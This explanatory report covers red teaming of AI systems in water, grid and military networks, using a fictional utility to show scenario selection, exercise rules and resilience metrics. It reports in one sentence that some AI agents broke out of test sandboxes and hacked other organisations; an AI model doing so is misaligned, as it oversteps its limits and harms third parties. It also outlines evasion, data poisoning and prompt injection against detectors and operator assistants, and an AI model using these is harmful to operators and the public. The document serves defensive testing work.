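# Red teaming of AI-enabled defence and critical control networks: methods, costs and limits of coverage

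## The systems tested and how a red-team exercise is run

Red teaming tests a system by having people or programs attack it as an adversary would, under agreed rules. The name comes from Cold War military games in which a red side played the Soviet forces. Today the red team attacks and the blue team defends, sometimes without knowing that an exercise is under way. A third group, the white cell, referees. It sets the rules, watches for danger and can stop the exercise.

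Companies have long hired red teams to break into their office networks. Testing waterworks, power grids and military networks is riskier, because a mistake by the testers can stop a pump or open a breaker. AI now does some of the monitoring, advising and acting in all of these systems.

### Controllers, SCADA and the physical process

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that run physical processes, as opposed to office IT. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, from the US standards institute NIST (2023), describes a typical OT system as a set of control loops. A sensor measures something, such as the level in a tank, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and sends a command to a pump, valve, breaker or motor. The process changes, the sensor measures the result, and the loop repeats.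 Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes. The usual controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that can run its loop with little human involvement.

Operators monitor and control a plant or network through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software. In one of NIST's examples, the control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new set points when needed. The operator sees readings that have passed through a sensor, a controller and a communications link, and does not observe the physical process directly. An attacker who can alter those readings can mislead both the operator and any AI that uses them as input.

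Dangerous processes often have a separate safety system, which forces the plant into a safe state when readings cross fixed limits. Engineers traditionally kept this system physically apart from the ordinary controls, though some newer designs let the two communicate.

Plant operators often cannot reboot a controller as security staff can usually reboot an office server, because many processes run continuously and an outage may need days or weeks of planning. NIST warns that indiscriminate use of IT security practices can disrupt timing and availability in operational technology (OT). A test that is routine on an office network can therefore cause an accident in a plant, which is why much red teaming of OT is done on copies. A cyber range is an isolated copy or model of a network, built for people to attack. A testbed is a laboratory setup that connects a network to real or simulated physical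 equipment.

### Where AI now sits

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance sorts AI by its distance from the physical process. Some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies or balance loads. Further from the process, predictive models search SCADA data and stored plant records for early signs of equipment trouble. Large language models (LLMs) are mostly used in the business network, often on data exported from the plant.

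An **anomaly detector** is a model that learns what normal readings look like and raises an alarm when new readings differ. Southern Water, an English utility, has about 32,000 level monitors in its sewers, and BBC's *AI sewers helping to prevent flooding* describes how the company's AI distinguishes the morning rush from rain or a forming blockage. The company credits the AI with cutting flooding inside homes by 40%. It also uses a vendor's AI to monitor 1,458 pumps and other critical assets. That system detected 63 equipment failures in a one-year trial, according to the vendor's text in Envirotec's *Technology firm signs asset monitoring deal with Southern Water* (2025).

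These are the companies' own figures, and they concern faults. A good record of detecting blockages is very little evidence that a system can withstand evasion or data poisoning, because an attacker, unlike a lump of fat in a sewer, may adapt to get past the detector. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a model's input so that the model misclassifies it. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data used to train the model, so that it learns to classify something harmful as normal.

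**Forecasting and dispatch.** Forecasting models predict demand, and dispatch means deciding which generators, pumps or loads run and when. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, has partnered with Google in a shift toward AI-driven forecasting. Some risks arise without an attacker. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of grid simulations in which overall performance began to decline as more operators adopted AI, because those without it struggled to respond to the unexpected moves of those with it. A red team working on such a grid needs attack-free runs for comparison. Otherwise it may blame its attack for problems that the AI would have caused anyway.

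**Operator assistants** are systems, increasingly LLMs, that summarise a situation and suggest what to do. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is developing and testing assistants for grid operators with Amazon Web Services. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* explains that the two organisations want to combine language models with built-in knowledge of physics because an LLM alone can produce confident errors. CISA and its partners say that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who thinks most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". If that is right, many utilities could not work out after an exercise whether the AI had helped or hindered.

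**Agents that defend networks.** AI agents take actions as well as give advice. US Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build them. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the task force has mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, including network analysts. Staff train the agents, run them in a sandbox, and then let them onto the Army's part of the Defense Department network. The commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, says that none has strayed so far. *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports him saying that a human is still in the loop for all of their work.

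A separate Army pilot, Project Griffin, aims to act faster by using agents that take in feeds from the Army's network sensors and carry out defensive measures automatically. These measures could include firewall changes and software patches, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats*. Lawrence, in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026), lists the controls the Army asked for: adjustable confidence thresholds for each level of response, a master kill switch that works within seconds, an undo function and a complete audit trail. In October 2026 the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for the pilot, worth a combined $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. The best reason to red-team the agents is that vulnerable ones "roaming around"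 would leave the network worse off than before, as Wayne Sok, a product manager for the Army's defensive cyber work, pointed out.

Drones and weapons use recognition models to pick out objects in camera, radar or other sensor data. Staff who choose targets earlier in the chain have the same need. At the Dynamic Front 26 exercise in Europe in early 2026, the US Army used in-house AI tools to gather and assess information on thousands of simulated threats and targets a day, according to Defense Daily's *Army Worked With 'In-House' AI Tools At European Exercise*. Testing such systems in the field is a separate discipline, in which testers have to manage ranges and vehicles and allow for the weather.

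### A fictional utility

The rest of this section uses a made-up company, Fernhollow Water, as an example. It supplies 200,000 people from one treatment works, with twelve pumping stations, six storage tanks and forty controllers. Two operators per shift run everything from one control room through a SCADA system. An independent safety system shuts off chemical dosing at fixed limits, and crews can still run the pumps by hand.

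Fernhollow has two AI systems. The anomaly detector was trained on eighteen months of flow, pressure, level and chlorine readings. Each minute it compares new readings with predicted values and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. The operator assistant is an LLM that uses a copy of the SCADA data, the alarm list and the company's manuals. It answers questions and suggests steps, but it cannot send commands to controllers. This follows the advice of CISA and its partners, who prefer that plants push data out to AI systems without giving those systems persistent inbound access. They also want plants to be able to fall back to conventional or manual control.

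Two weaknesses are visible before anyone attacks. The first is that the operators, the detector and the assistant all depend on the same sensors, so a false reading reaches all three. The guidance suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including their own senses. The second is that false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose the detector gives a false alarm in one minute out of a thousand. That is 1.44 false alarms a day, or about 525 a year. If Fernhollow suffers one real attack in that year, and the detector catches it with a single alarm, about one alarm in 526 is real, and operators who have learned to dismiss alarms may well dismiss it.

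The same arithmetic applies to military tools. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) reports that a prototype of Panoptic Junction, the Army's monitoring platform, detected malicious activity 87% of the time. Without a false-alarm rate, readers cannot work out from that figure how many alerts an analyst would have to review.

PNNL has built a scale-model treatment plant, similar to Fernhollow, with real pumps, valves, tanks, sensors and PLCs. According to PNNL, CISA holds red-team/blue-team exercises on it. The model can simulate badly treated water, an overflowing tank, and operators losing track of what the plant is doing.

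### The exercise, step by step

The joint guidance lists AI red teaming among the regular checks on an AI system but gives no procedure. In practice, an exercise has roughly these stages.

The exercise begins with an **objective**, which the utility's management sets with the white cell. Fernhollow might ask whether an intruder who controls one office laptop could make a tank overflow before the control room staff notice. An objective such as "test our security" would be too vague to pass or fail. The objective depends on which attacker and target the planners choose, based on threat reports and the damage they fear most.

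The **scope** lists what will be tested. Fernhollow's scope includes its office network, a testbed copy of its SCADA system, and copies of the detector and the assistant, but excludes the live dosing controllers and the safety system. If a vendor hosts the assistant, the vendor must also agree to the test. For AI in general, CISA and its partners recommend testing first on purpose-built test infrastructure, then on more realistic non-production systems, and only then in production.

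The **rules of engagement** are the written limits on what the red team may touch, when, and with what effects. At Fernhollow, the team may look around the live office network but may change process values only on the testbed. It may not work during storms or peak demand. The rules also list the few people who know about the exercise and their night-time phone numbers. Management signs the document because much of what a red team does would be a crime without permission.

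The next choice is the red team's **starting access**. The team can begin outside the network with no access, or inside it with an account or machine that the utility provides. Exercises that start inside are called assumed breach exercises. They save the weeks that a break-in may take and use the time to test the inner defences, but they don't test how hard it is to get in. With AI, another choice is how much the red team may know about the model. A team with a full copy of the detector can take its time searching for blind spots, while one that sees only whether an alarm went off has a much harder and probably more realistic job.

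During **execution**, the red team works toward the objective and logs every action with the time. At Fernhollow, it might feed altered readings to the copy of the detector, or plant misleading instructions in a document that the assistant will process, a technique called prompt injection. The blue team responds as it normally would. The white cell follows both sides, answers questions about the rules, and keeps the blue team from calling the police about a break-in that is part of the exercise.

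Safety stops need to be agreed in advance, because people reason poorly about them in the moment. The white cell halts the exercise if a live reading leaves its normal range, if the red team reaches something outside the scope, or if there are signs of a real intruder. Any operator can also call a halt. The red team then stops, discloses what it has changed, and helps to undo it. If the attacker is a program, a written rule is not enough by itself, and the exercise needs technical limits such as an isolated network and a switch that cuts the program off. Lawrence notes that several AI companies have disclosed that their agents broke out of test sandboxes and hacked other organisations.

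The report compares the red team's log with the blue team's to reconstruct what happened and when. It should also state the coverage, meaning the share of relevant attacks, system states and conditions that the test tried. Coverage matters most after a null result, in which the red team did not reach its objective. For example, the report can state that the red team failed in two weeks, working from inside the office network in dry weather, but it can't conclude from this that the plant is secure.

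**Repair** is the job of the utility's engineers and their vendors. In OT it can be slow, since a change to a controller may have to wait for the next planned outage. Repairing the detector may mean retraining it, which can unintentionally make it worse at other things. In the **retest**, the red team should repeat the original attack and then try variations on it, because the detector may have learned to recognise only the original. Some organisations then adopt continuous red teaming, repeating attack tests on a schedule or after each change, usually with automation.

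### What red teaming is not

Penetration testers look for weaknesses in a defined system, show that an attacker could use them, and list them for the defenders, who normally know about the test. In a red-team exercise, the testers pursue an objective and may need only one of those weaknesses to reach it. The exercise also tests whether people notice the attack and how they respond. Fernhollow could fix every weakness on a penetration tester's list and still have operators who ignore alarms.

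Adversary emulation is red teaming that reproduces the known methods of a particular attacker. This makes the exercise a more realistic test against that attacker, but the red team is not free to try other methods that might work.

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their response to a scripted attack without touching a computer. The US Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes one that the Army held at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. Fourteen senior executives from technology companies spent half a day on a scenario in which an adversary's AI attacked Army networks faster than people could respond. Such an exercise can expose confusion over who decides what, but it cannot test whether a defence works.

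Adversarial testing of a single model is narrower still. Researchers might feed Fernhollow's detector a thousand altered readings and count its mistakes. This gives the model's error rate under those alterations, but it doesn't establish whether an attacker could get into a position to alter the readings, or whether an operator would have noticed the problem on another gauge.

The phrase "AI red teaming" is confusing because it can mean either attacking an AI system or using AI to attack. NLR, the US energy laboratory formerly called NREL, does both, and its *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* separates them. Under "security of AI", the laboratory studies how well AI systems in grid operations withstand attack. In one project that develops AI to protect solar and other small power sources, it red-teams the models in its cyber range. Under "security from AI", it studies how attackers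 could use models, and in its Cyber-GOAT project it is building an AI tool that red-teams operational technology on its own.

The Army is also working on AI attackers. A tool called GHOSTCREW predicts lines of attack and advises the Army's red teams, and FedTech reports that human operatives make the final decisions. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that the Army also plans automated purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders share what they find as they go. When AI does the attacking, the plan must also include a token budget, which limits how much text an agent may process in a run. This budget determines much of the run's cost, and an AI attacker may fail because it has used it up.

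An exercise can pit an AI attacker against an AI defender. It still helps to specify which one a finding is about, since an AI tool's success in breaking into Fernhollow's office network is not evidence about Fernhollow's detector.

### Measuring resilience

An exercise can measure resilience by the time to detect an attack, the time to contain it, the function kept during it, and the time to restore function afterward. For Fernhollow, function at any moment is the share of customers' demand that the utility meets with water at proper pressure and within quality limits.

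In a hypothetical exercise on the testbed, the red team makes its first move at 09:00 and begins to disturb a pumping station at 13:00. Service in the modelled district falls to 90% for twenty minutes and to 60% for the next hour. It then rises to 80% and stays there for the four hours of repair.

| Measure | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Red team's first action | A defender recognises the activity as suspicious | 09:00 to 13:20, or 4 h 20 min |
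| Time to contain | Detection | Red team can no longer spread or change the process | 13:20 to 14:20, or 1 h |
| Function kept | First effect on the process | Restoration | Average 77%, lowest 60% |
| Time to restore | Containment | Normal service under normal control, on equipment that staff have checked | 14:20 to 18:20, or 4 h |

The average weights each level of service by its duration: (90 × 20 + 60 × 60 + 80 × 240) / 320, which is just under 77. It covers the whole period up to restoration because a defender can contain almost any attack at once by shutting down the plant, and would score well for doing so if measurement stopped at containment. The same problem applies to automated defence. An agent that noticed the disturbance and cut off the pumping station at 13:01 would shorten the time to detect by 19 minutes and reduce the time to contain from an hour to almost nothing. If cutting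 off the station also stopped the pumps, customers might have been better off with the slower human response.

Some runs have no detection time because the blue team never noticed the attack. Those runs belong in the results as "not detected within four days", or however long the exercise lasted. Averaging only the detected attacks would make the defenders look quicker than they are.

In a working plant, a red team can measure how long defenders take to detect and contain it, but it cannot measure loss of function or recovery because the rules of engagement forbid it to cut off anyone's water. Those two figures have to come from a testbed, a simulation or an engineer's estimate.

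## How attack scenarios are chosen

A scenario specifies an attacker, a starting point and an objective. For example, a criminal gang with one stolen staff password tries to stop the pumps. Fernhollow could write thousands of scenarios but test only a few. To choose them, its planners can copy known attackers, work backward from the damage they fear most, go through a catalogue of attack techniques, or let an algorithm search a simulation for failures. Each method would give the red team different targets.

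### Starting from known attackers

The European Central Bank (ECB) first published its framework for this kind of test, Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming (TIBER-EU), in May 2018, according to its *TIBER-EU Guide* (2025). The framework is mainly for banks and other financial firms, but a country may extend it to utilities. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has since made such tests compulsory for the most important financial firms. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) says significant banks must be tested at least once every three years. These "threat-led penetration tests", as they are called in DORA, are red-team exercises run on live systems without the blue team's knowledge.

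In the preparation stage, the firm appoints a control team of a few insiders, who do much of the white cell's job, and decides which critical functions to test. An outside intelligence company then spends four to six weeks investigating which groups are likely to attack the firm, how they work, and what an attacker could learn about the firm, such as leaked passwords or exposed systems.

The intelligence company proposes a long list of scenarios, and the head of the control team picks at least three. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which contains the rules for DORA tests, allows at most one scenario that departs from known threats. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) calls this optional scenario "scenario-X" and suggests using it for methods that experts expect but nobody has seen yet. Together, the threat-led scenarios must cover a service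 interruption, data corruption and an information leak.

The testers take two or three weeks to write a plan and then attack for at least 12 weeks. Afterward the control team tells the blue team about the test. Within ten weeks both sides write reports and replay the attack together. Once the authority has checked the reports, the firm has eight weeks to write a repair plan.

Suppose Fernhollow volunteers for a TIBER test. The intelligence company might report on a criminal gang that extorts money from utilities, a political group that tampers with poorly protected equipment, and a state-backed group that collects network plans for later use. The testers' objectives would then be, respectively, to lock staff out of the SCADA system, to make a tank overflow, and to steal the controller settings. Fernhollow would have to adapt the second objective by ending the live test at access to the SCADA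 workstation and causing the overflow on the testbed. A tester on a bank's live system can likewise prove access to the payment software without moving any money.

The ECB wants scenario writers to focus on "what is realistic rather than theoretically possible", and what looks realistic is mostly what has happened before. Banks can learn from a long record of attacks, but a water company has a shorter record and may have none for attacks on a newly installed anomaly detector. Scenario-X can include such an attack, but only if somebody thinks of it. Testers also run only three scenarios every three years, an average of one a year.

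### Working backward from the worst outcome

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government laboratory, spent years closing vulnerabilities in energy systems and concluded that nobody could patch them all, according to *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025). They developed consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE), which assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will get in. INL has since run more than 35 training and security engagements with large US utilities and defence installations.

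Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, set out four phases:

1. Engineers and security staff list events that would cripple the organisation, then strike out any that an attacker could not cause by cyber means. They consider past accidents and natural disasters too, because an attacker may be able to cause on purpose what a broken pump once caused by chance.
2. They map the systems, suppliers and documents that the worst events depend on.
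3. They take the attacker's side and work out what the attacker would have to know, reach and do.
4. They change the engineering so that the event can no longer happen through a cyberattack. Where they can't, they set alarms on the things the attacker would need.

To rank the events, the team scores each one on six criteria, giving 0, 1, 3 or 5 points for no, low, medium or high impact. It multiplies each score by a weight, usually from 1 to 3, adds the results, and divides the total by the highest possible total. INL's worked example is an accident at a new power plant, which lost its control system in a power interruption. The oil pumps for its steam turbine failed to start, and the damage and lost income came to $42 million. The event scored 38 points out of 70, or 54%.

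Here are three events at Fernhollow, with INL's example weights and invented scores:

| Criterion (weight) | One tank overflows | Poorly disinfected water reaches all customers | Most controllers fail at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area affected (3) | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Duration (3) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Amount of equipment attacked (3) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Loss of confidence in the system (2) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Safety (2) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
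| Cost (1) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total out of 70** | **14 (20%)** | **46 (66%)** | **48 (69%)** |

The overflowing tank, which looked like a sensible objective in the earlier planning example, ranks last by a wide margin. The failure of the controllers ranks first because Fernhollow would need weeks to replace them, even though crews could run the pumps by hand in the meantime. But raising the safety weight to 3, as INL suggests for an organisation most concerned about safety, is enough to put bad water first, 68% to 65%. INL tells teams to write down the reasons for their scores and weights, which is sensible because a team that wanted a particular answer could probably choose numbers that produced it.

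Suppose Fernhollow takes both top events into the later phases. Customers would receive bad water for long only if the chlorine readings looked normal, and the operators, the detector and the assistant all use the same readings. This makes the readings what INL calls a choke point, a place that many routes of attack must pass through. A second chlorine analyser, wired to its own shut-off valve and not connected to any network, would protect customers even if the attacker controlled everything on the SCADA screen. The red team could then test whether it does.

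Oberhaus describes the method's use at a natural gas company that wanted to know how a cyberattack could cut gas to power stations. The team started with thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed its focus to a handful of compressor stations and digital assets that needed better protection.

The method also discards many scenarios. INL deliberately leaves likelihood out of the ranking, so Fernhollow would drop the tank overflow even though a modest attacker is much more likely to manage that than to disable forty controllers. The team can't rank an event that nobody thought of, and Freeman and colleagues caution that the attack routes from the third phase are "not all-inclusive". They advise teams to choose one plausible route to each target, either the easiest or one that exposes misplaced trust. The finished analysis would also be very useful to an attacker, so INL wants a plan for protecting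 the information before anyone starts collecting it.

### Working through a catalogue

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used in real intrusions. The part covering industrial control systems (ICS) groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's intermediate goal, such as getting in, avoiding detection or preventing operators from responding. MITRE's ATLAS is a similar catalogue for attacks on AI. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) recommends ATLAS as a shared vocabulary and says that teams without one often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

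A planner begins with a list of the plant's equipment and looks up the techniques that apply to it. This is difficult because industries have different names for the same device. Industrial Cyber's *MITRE launches ATT&CK v18, expands ICS framework with new Asset objects* describes a field that links these names to common functions and techniques. The planner then marks the techniques that the defenders think they can detect. The red team can try the unmarked techniques to measure the gap in detection, or the marked ones to check whether the defenders can detect them.

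Another way to narrow the list is to look for techniques that many attacks share. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), part of MITRE, did this for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can act without continuous human oversight. It mapped attacks on the agent to ATLAS and identified the techniques attackers relied on. These techniques are choke points similar to INL's, but in the sequence of an attack instead of the layout of a plant.

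A scenario has to connect individual techniques, because the steps of an attack depend on one another. Planners often connect them with an attack tree, a diagram with the objective at its root and the possible routes as branches. To build *CyScenarioBench*, a set of tests for AI attackers, Irregular's researchers study a real incident, arrange the attacker's decisions and constraints as a tree, and create a new network on which to run the scenario. They keep the networks private because a language model may have memorised published ones. Memorisation is also a concern on the Fernhollow testbed, where an AI attacker that repeats a famous attack may only be recalling it.

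Fernhollow might take these objectives from the industrial catalogue: locking operators out, suppressing alarms and falsifying the SCADA display. ATLAS adds objectives aimed at the AI: evading the detector, poisoning the data for its next retraining, and misleading the assistant through prompt injection.

Planners then have to decide how much evidence to require before including a technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in ATLAS as of September 2025, and introduces a grade for the evidence behind each one. A technique is graded "feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting. If Fernhollow excludes every technique that criminals haven't yet used, it will leave out some of the AI attacks that threat intelligence had already missed.

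Catalogues also lag behind attackers. According to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of ATT&CK, dated 13 October 2026, added attacks on US water utilities, so Fernhollow could not have found them in earlier versions. ATLAS is also changing quickly. In May 2026, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reported that its Secure AI project had helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

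Ticking off techniques can give a false sense of progress, because one technique may have many variants. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced the first sub-techniques in the industrial catalogue. A team that had already ticked the parent technique might find that it had tested only one of several variants. A catalogue also contains no information about Fernhollow's pipes. Falsifying a tank reading could be harmless on one night and disastrous on another, but the team would tick the same technique in both cases.

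### Searching a simulation for failures

Algorithms can look for the bad night. In the mid-2010s, researchers developed adaptive stress testing to find failures in ACAS X, a system that warns aircraft pilots of possible collisions. The method needs a simulator, a definition of failure and a model of ordinary disturbances, such as sensor noise. At each time step *t*, the algorithm chooses a disturbance *x*ₜ, which has probability *p*(*x*ₜ) in normal operation. Among all the sequences that end in failure, it looks for the one with the highest total

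log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂) + … + log *p*(*x*ₙ).

The algorithm adds the logarithms of the probabilities of the disturbances in each failure sequence and selects the sequence with the highest total. If the disturbances are independent, this is the most likely way for the system to fail. Suppose one freak event with a probability of one in a million would empty a tank, and so would three ordinary events in a row, each with a probability of one in ten. In base 10, the freak event scores −6 and the ordinary sequence scores −3, so the algorithm selects the ordinary sequence. One reason to run the search is that engineers tend to worry about the freak event instead.

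Random trials would rarely find a sequence that causes a failure. Adaptive stress testing therefore uses methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A run that ends without a failure gets a penalty, which is often smaller if the run came close to one. Over many runs, the program concentrates on the sequences that look most likely to cause a failure.

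An attacker chooses disturbances deliberately, so a red team would have to change the score. At Fernhollow, it could replace the probability of each disturbance with a penalty for how many readings the attacker alters and by how much. The objective would be to drain a tank below its safe minimum before the detector raises an alarm. In our example, the search finds that this is easiest while two pumping stations are down for maintenance, which happened only twice in the eighteen months of training data, so the detector never learned what normal readings look like in that state.

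A PNNL project uses reinforcement learning to generate attack sequences. According to the laboratory, experts now draft these by hand, which is slow and expensive, and especially hard where computers, communications and physical processes interact. In the project's design, a learning program proposes an attack of several steps across the network and the physical process. A detailed emulator of the system calculates what would happen, and the program uses the result to improve its next proposal. Human experts can add their knowledge to guide the learning. The whole process runs offline. PNNL's description covers the project's design and aims but not its results, so it shows only that the approach is under development.

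The search results depend on the simulator. If Fernhollow's model contains pumps and tanks but no people, the search cannot find an attack that works by telephoning an operator. If the model gets the physics slightly wrong, the algorithm may find failures that exist only in the model, and a good optimiser is rather likely to. The red team should therefore replay the best candidates on the testbed before anyone pays for fixes.

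### What each method finds at Fernhollow

| Scenario | Known attackers | Worst outcome | Catalogue | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals lock staff out of SCADA | Yes | No, below the threshold | Yes | No, outside the model |
| A political group makes a tank overflow | Yes | No, below the threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Poorly disinfected water reaches all customers | No | Yes | Individual steps only | Yes, if the model includes water quality |
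| Most controllers fail at once | No | Yes | Individual steps only | No, outside the model |
| Planted instructions mislead the assistant | No | No | Yes | No, outside the model |
| Corrupted data weakens the detector at its next retraining | No | No | Yes | No, outside the model |
| False readings keep the detector silent while a tank drains | Only as scenario-X | The shared sensors, but not the attack | The type of attack | The attack and the conditions for it |

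These entries are for an invented plant, and a different intelligence report or a larger simulator would change some of them, but the reasons behind them are general. Only the consequence method finds the mass failure of controllers, because the harm comes from the weeks of replacement work, which the other methods don't include. The attacks on the assistant and on the training data come only from ATLAS.

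ATLAS would prompt the red team to try evading the detector, but the team might spend a fortnight altering readings on ordinary days, fail, and report that the detector is robust. The search finds the maintenance period, when the detector can be evaded, but it can't establish whether a real intruder could alter those readings or would want to. The consequence method adds a cheap remedy, a float switch in the tank that doesn't use the network and would raise an alarm regardless of the detector's output.

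A utility that can afford only one exercise could combine the methods by taking the objective from the consequence analysis, choosing the attacker's skills and route from intelligence and the catalogues, and using a simulator to time the attack. The exercise would not faithfully imitate any known group, but that is probably an acceptable tradeoff for a plant with few past attacks to imitate.

### Assumptions about access, knowledge and time

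Two red teams with the same objective can get opposite results because their planners gave them different starting points. Suppose a team has a 20% chance of breaking into Fernhollow's office network in the time allowed and, once there, an 80% chance of reaching the SCADA copy. It succeeds 16% of the time (0.2 × 0.8) if it starts outside the network and 80% of the time if it starts inside. A team that starts outside therefore fails 84% of the time, and management could easily conclude that the plant is well protected even though its inner defences fail 80% of the time.

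This is the argument for assumed breach, in which testers start inside the network, but such a test doesn't measure how often outsiders get in. A plant that outsiders enter one time in five could get the same result as one they enter nine times in ten.

Assumed breach can also distort the time to detect, in either direction. A real intruder might spend three weeks getting in unnoticed, and an exercise that starts inside the network omits those weeks, which makes the defenders look better than they are. The exercise can also make them look worse than they are, because they might have caught the intruder at the point of entry, where they had the best chance.

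INL assumes the strongest attacker, one with every password, physical access, expert knowledge of the process, and whatever equipment and engineers the attack requires. That suits a search for the worst possible damage, but the analysis cannot show that the defenders would have kept the attacker out, because it assumes the attacker already has access.

TIBER's testers are nearer to the opposite extreme. The ECB acknowledges that real attackers may prepare for months and ignore the law and ethics, while testers have limited time and must respect both. The framework offers two ways to compensate. One is for the firm to give the testers information in advance, which makes the test "grey box" instead of "black box". The ECB allows this only if an advanced attacker with more time and fewer scruples could have obtained the same information. For Fernhollow's detector, whether that condition is met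 depends partly on where the model came from. If the vendor sells an identical model to many utilities, a determined attacker could plausibly get a copy and study it. If Fernhollow trained its own, the attacker would also need some of Fernhollow's readings.

Algorithmic search assumes that failed attempts carry no risk, so it overstates the danger unless the attacker could have practised on an accurate copy of the plant. The program can fail ten thousand times in the simulator and then report the one attack that worked, but an intruder in a live plant may set off an alarm on the first attempt.

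Whether the defenders know about the test also matters. The European Commission requires secrecy in DORA tests because staff who expect an attack are likely to be more alert than usual. If Fernhollow's operators know the exercise is this week, they may well double-check a tank reading they would normally trust.

TIBER's other way to compensate is the "leg-up", help that the control team gives when the testers are stuck, such as an account on the next system. The team may not simply give the testers their target or switch off the security controls. A leg-up turns the rest of that scenario into an assumed-breach exercise, so the ECB requires the testers' report to list every one. If Fernhollow's testers were stuck at the office network for nine weeks, received an account, and made the tank on the testbed overflow in the tenth, a report that mentioned only the overflow would omit the only defence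 that had stopped them.

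## Tabletop and live exercises with human teams

Once planners have a scenario, a team can either talk through its response in a tabletop exercise or carry it out in a live one. Suppose Fernhollow picks the scenario in which customers receive poorly disinfected water while the chlorine readings look normal. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator announces that a laboratory sample has failed, and the shift supervisor says she would switch the dosing to manual within ten minutes. In a live exercise on the testbed, she gets the same news while three other alarms are sounding. She phones the works manager to ask whether she may override the controls, he doesn't answer, and the switch takes her 35 minutes.

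The tabletop recorded what she expected to do and the live exercise recorded what she did under time pressure, so Fernhollow would want both. The tabletop takes only a morning and might have exposed the confusion over permission before anyone built a testbed.

### What people find by talking

Tabletop exercises are good at finding gaps in communication, authority and manual fallback. These are mostly gaps in plans, and participants expose them by disagreeing. For example, if the facilitator asks who is allowed to disconnect the anomaly detector, the supervisor might say that she is, while the manager thinks only the vendor is.

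Simple arithmetic can expose other gaps. Suppose a plan requires all twelve of Fernhollow's pumping stations to be under manual control within an hour. If three crews are on duty at night, and each takes 40 minutes to reach a station and switch it over, the last station will not be under manual control until 160 minutes have passed.

A tabletop exercise won't reveal that the hand switch at one station has rusted solid, because participants only talk through their response. It also can't establish whether the attack would work, because the facilitator begins by telling everyone that it has worked. Fernhollow's staff could spend all morning discussing falsified chlorine readings without learning whether an intruder could falsify them.

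The aims of the first US government tabletops on AI incidents suited the format. In June 2024, CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which brings together government agencies, companies and foreign partners, talked through an incident involving an AI-enabled system. CISA says participants worked through how their organisations would share information and coordinate a response. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, this exercise and a second one aimed to find out what information people need about an AI incident beyond what they would share about a conventional one. The lessons were to go into a playbook for handling such incidents jointly.

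CISA also published the scenario, which has three modules. *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, a notice from WaterISAC, the US water sector's centre for sharing security information, pointed utilities to it. A company like Fernhollow could therefore adapt the scenario for its own staff. The company would learn whom to call if someone tampered with the operator assistant, but not how hard it would be to tamper with.

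The U.S. Army describes its April 2026 tabletop as an effort to speed up the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence. The executives who took part came from companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike, which sell AI or security products. Participants agreed that people alone can't keep up with an AI attacker, and they may well be right, but their agreement is weak evidence because the scenario assumed that the attack was too fast for people.

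### A grid exercise with 370 organisations

GridEx is between a tabletop and a live exercise. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the grid, holds it every two years through its information-sharing centre, the E-ISAC. The eighth round took place on 18 and 19 November 2025, with an executive tabletop on the 20th. The American Public Power Association (2025) counted more than 370 participating organisations, up 48% from 2023.

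The GridEx VIII scenario was a coordinated cyber and physical attack by a hostile state, according to SANS Institute's *GridEx VIII 2025 Training Registration Page*. In the main part, called distributed play, organisations across the continent carried out their own emergency plans at the same time. Because real staff follow real plans, GridEx can show whether a utility reaches the right people and how long that takes, which a pure discussion cannot. However, the attack is simulated, so the exercise doesn't test whether an intruder could open a breaker.

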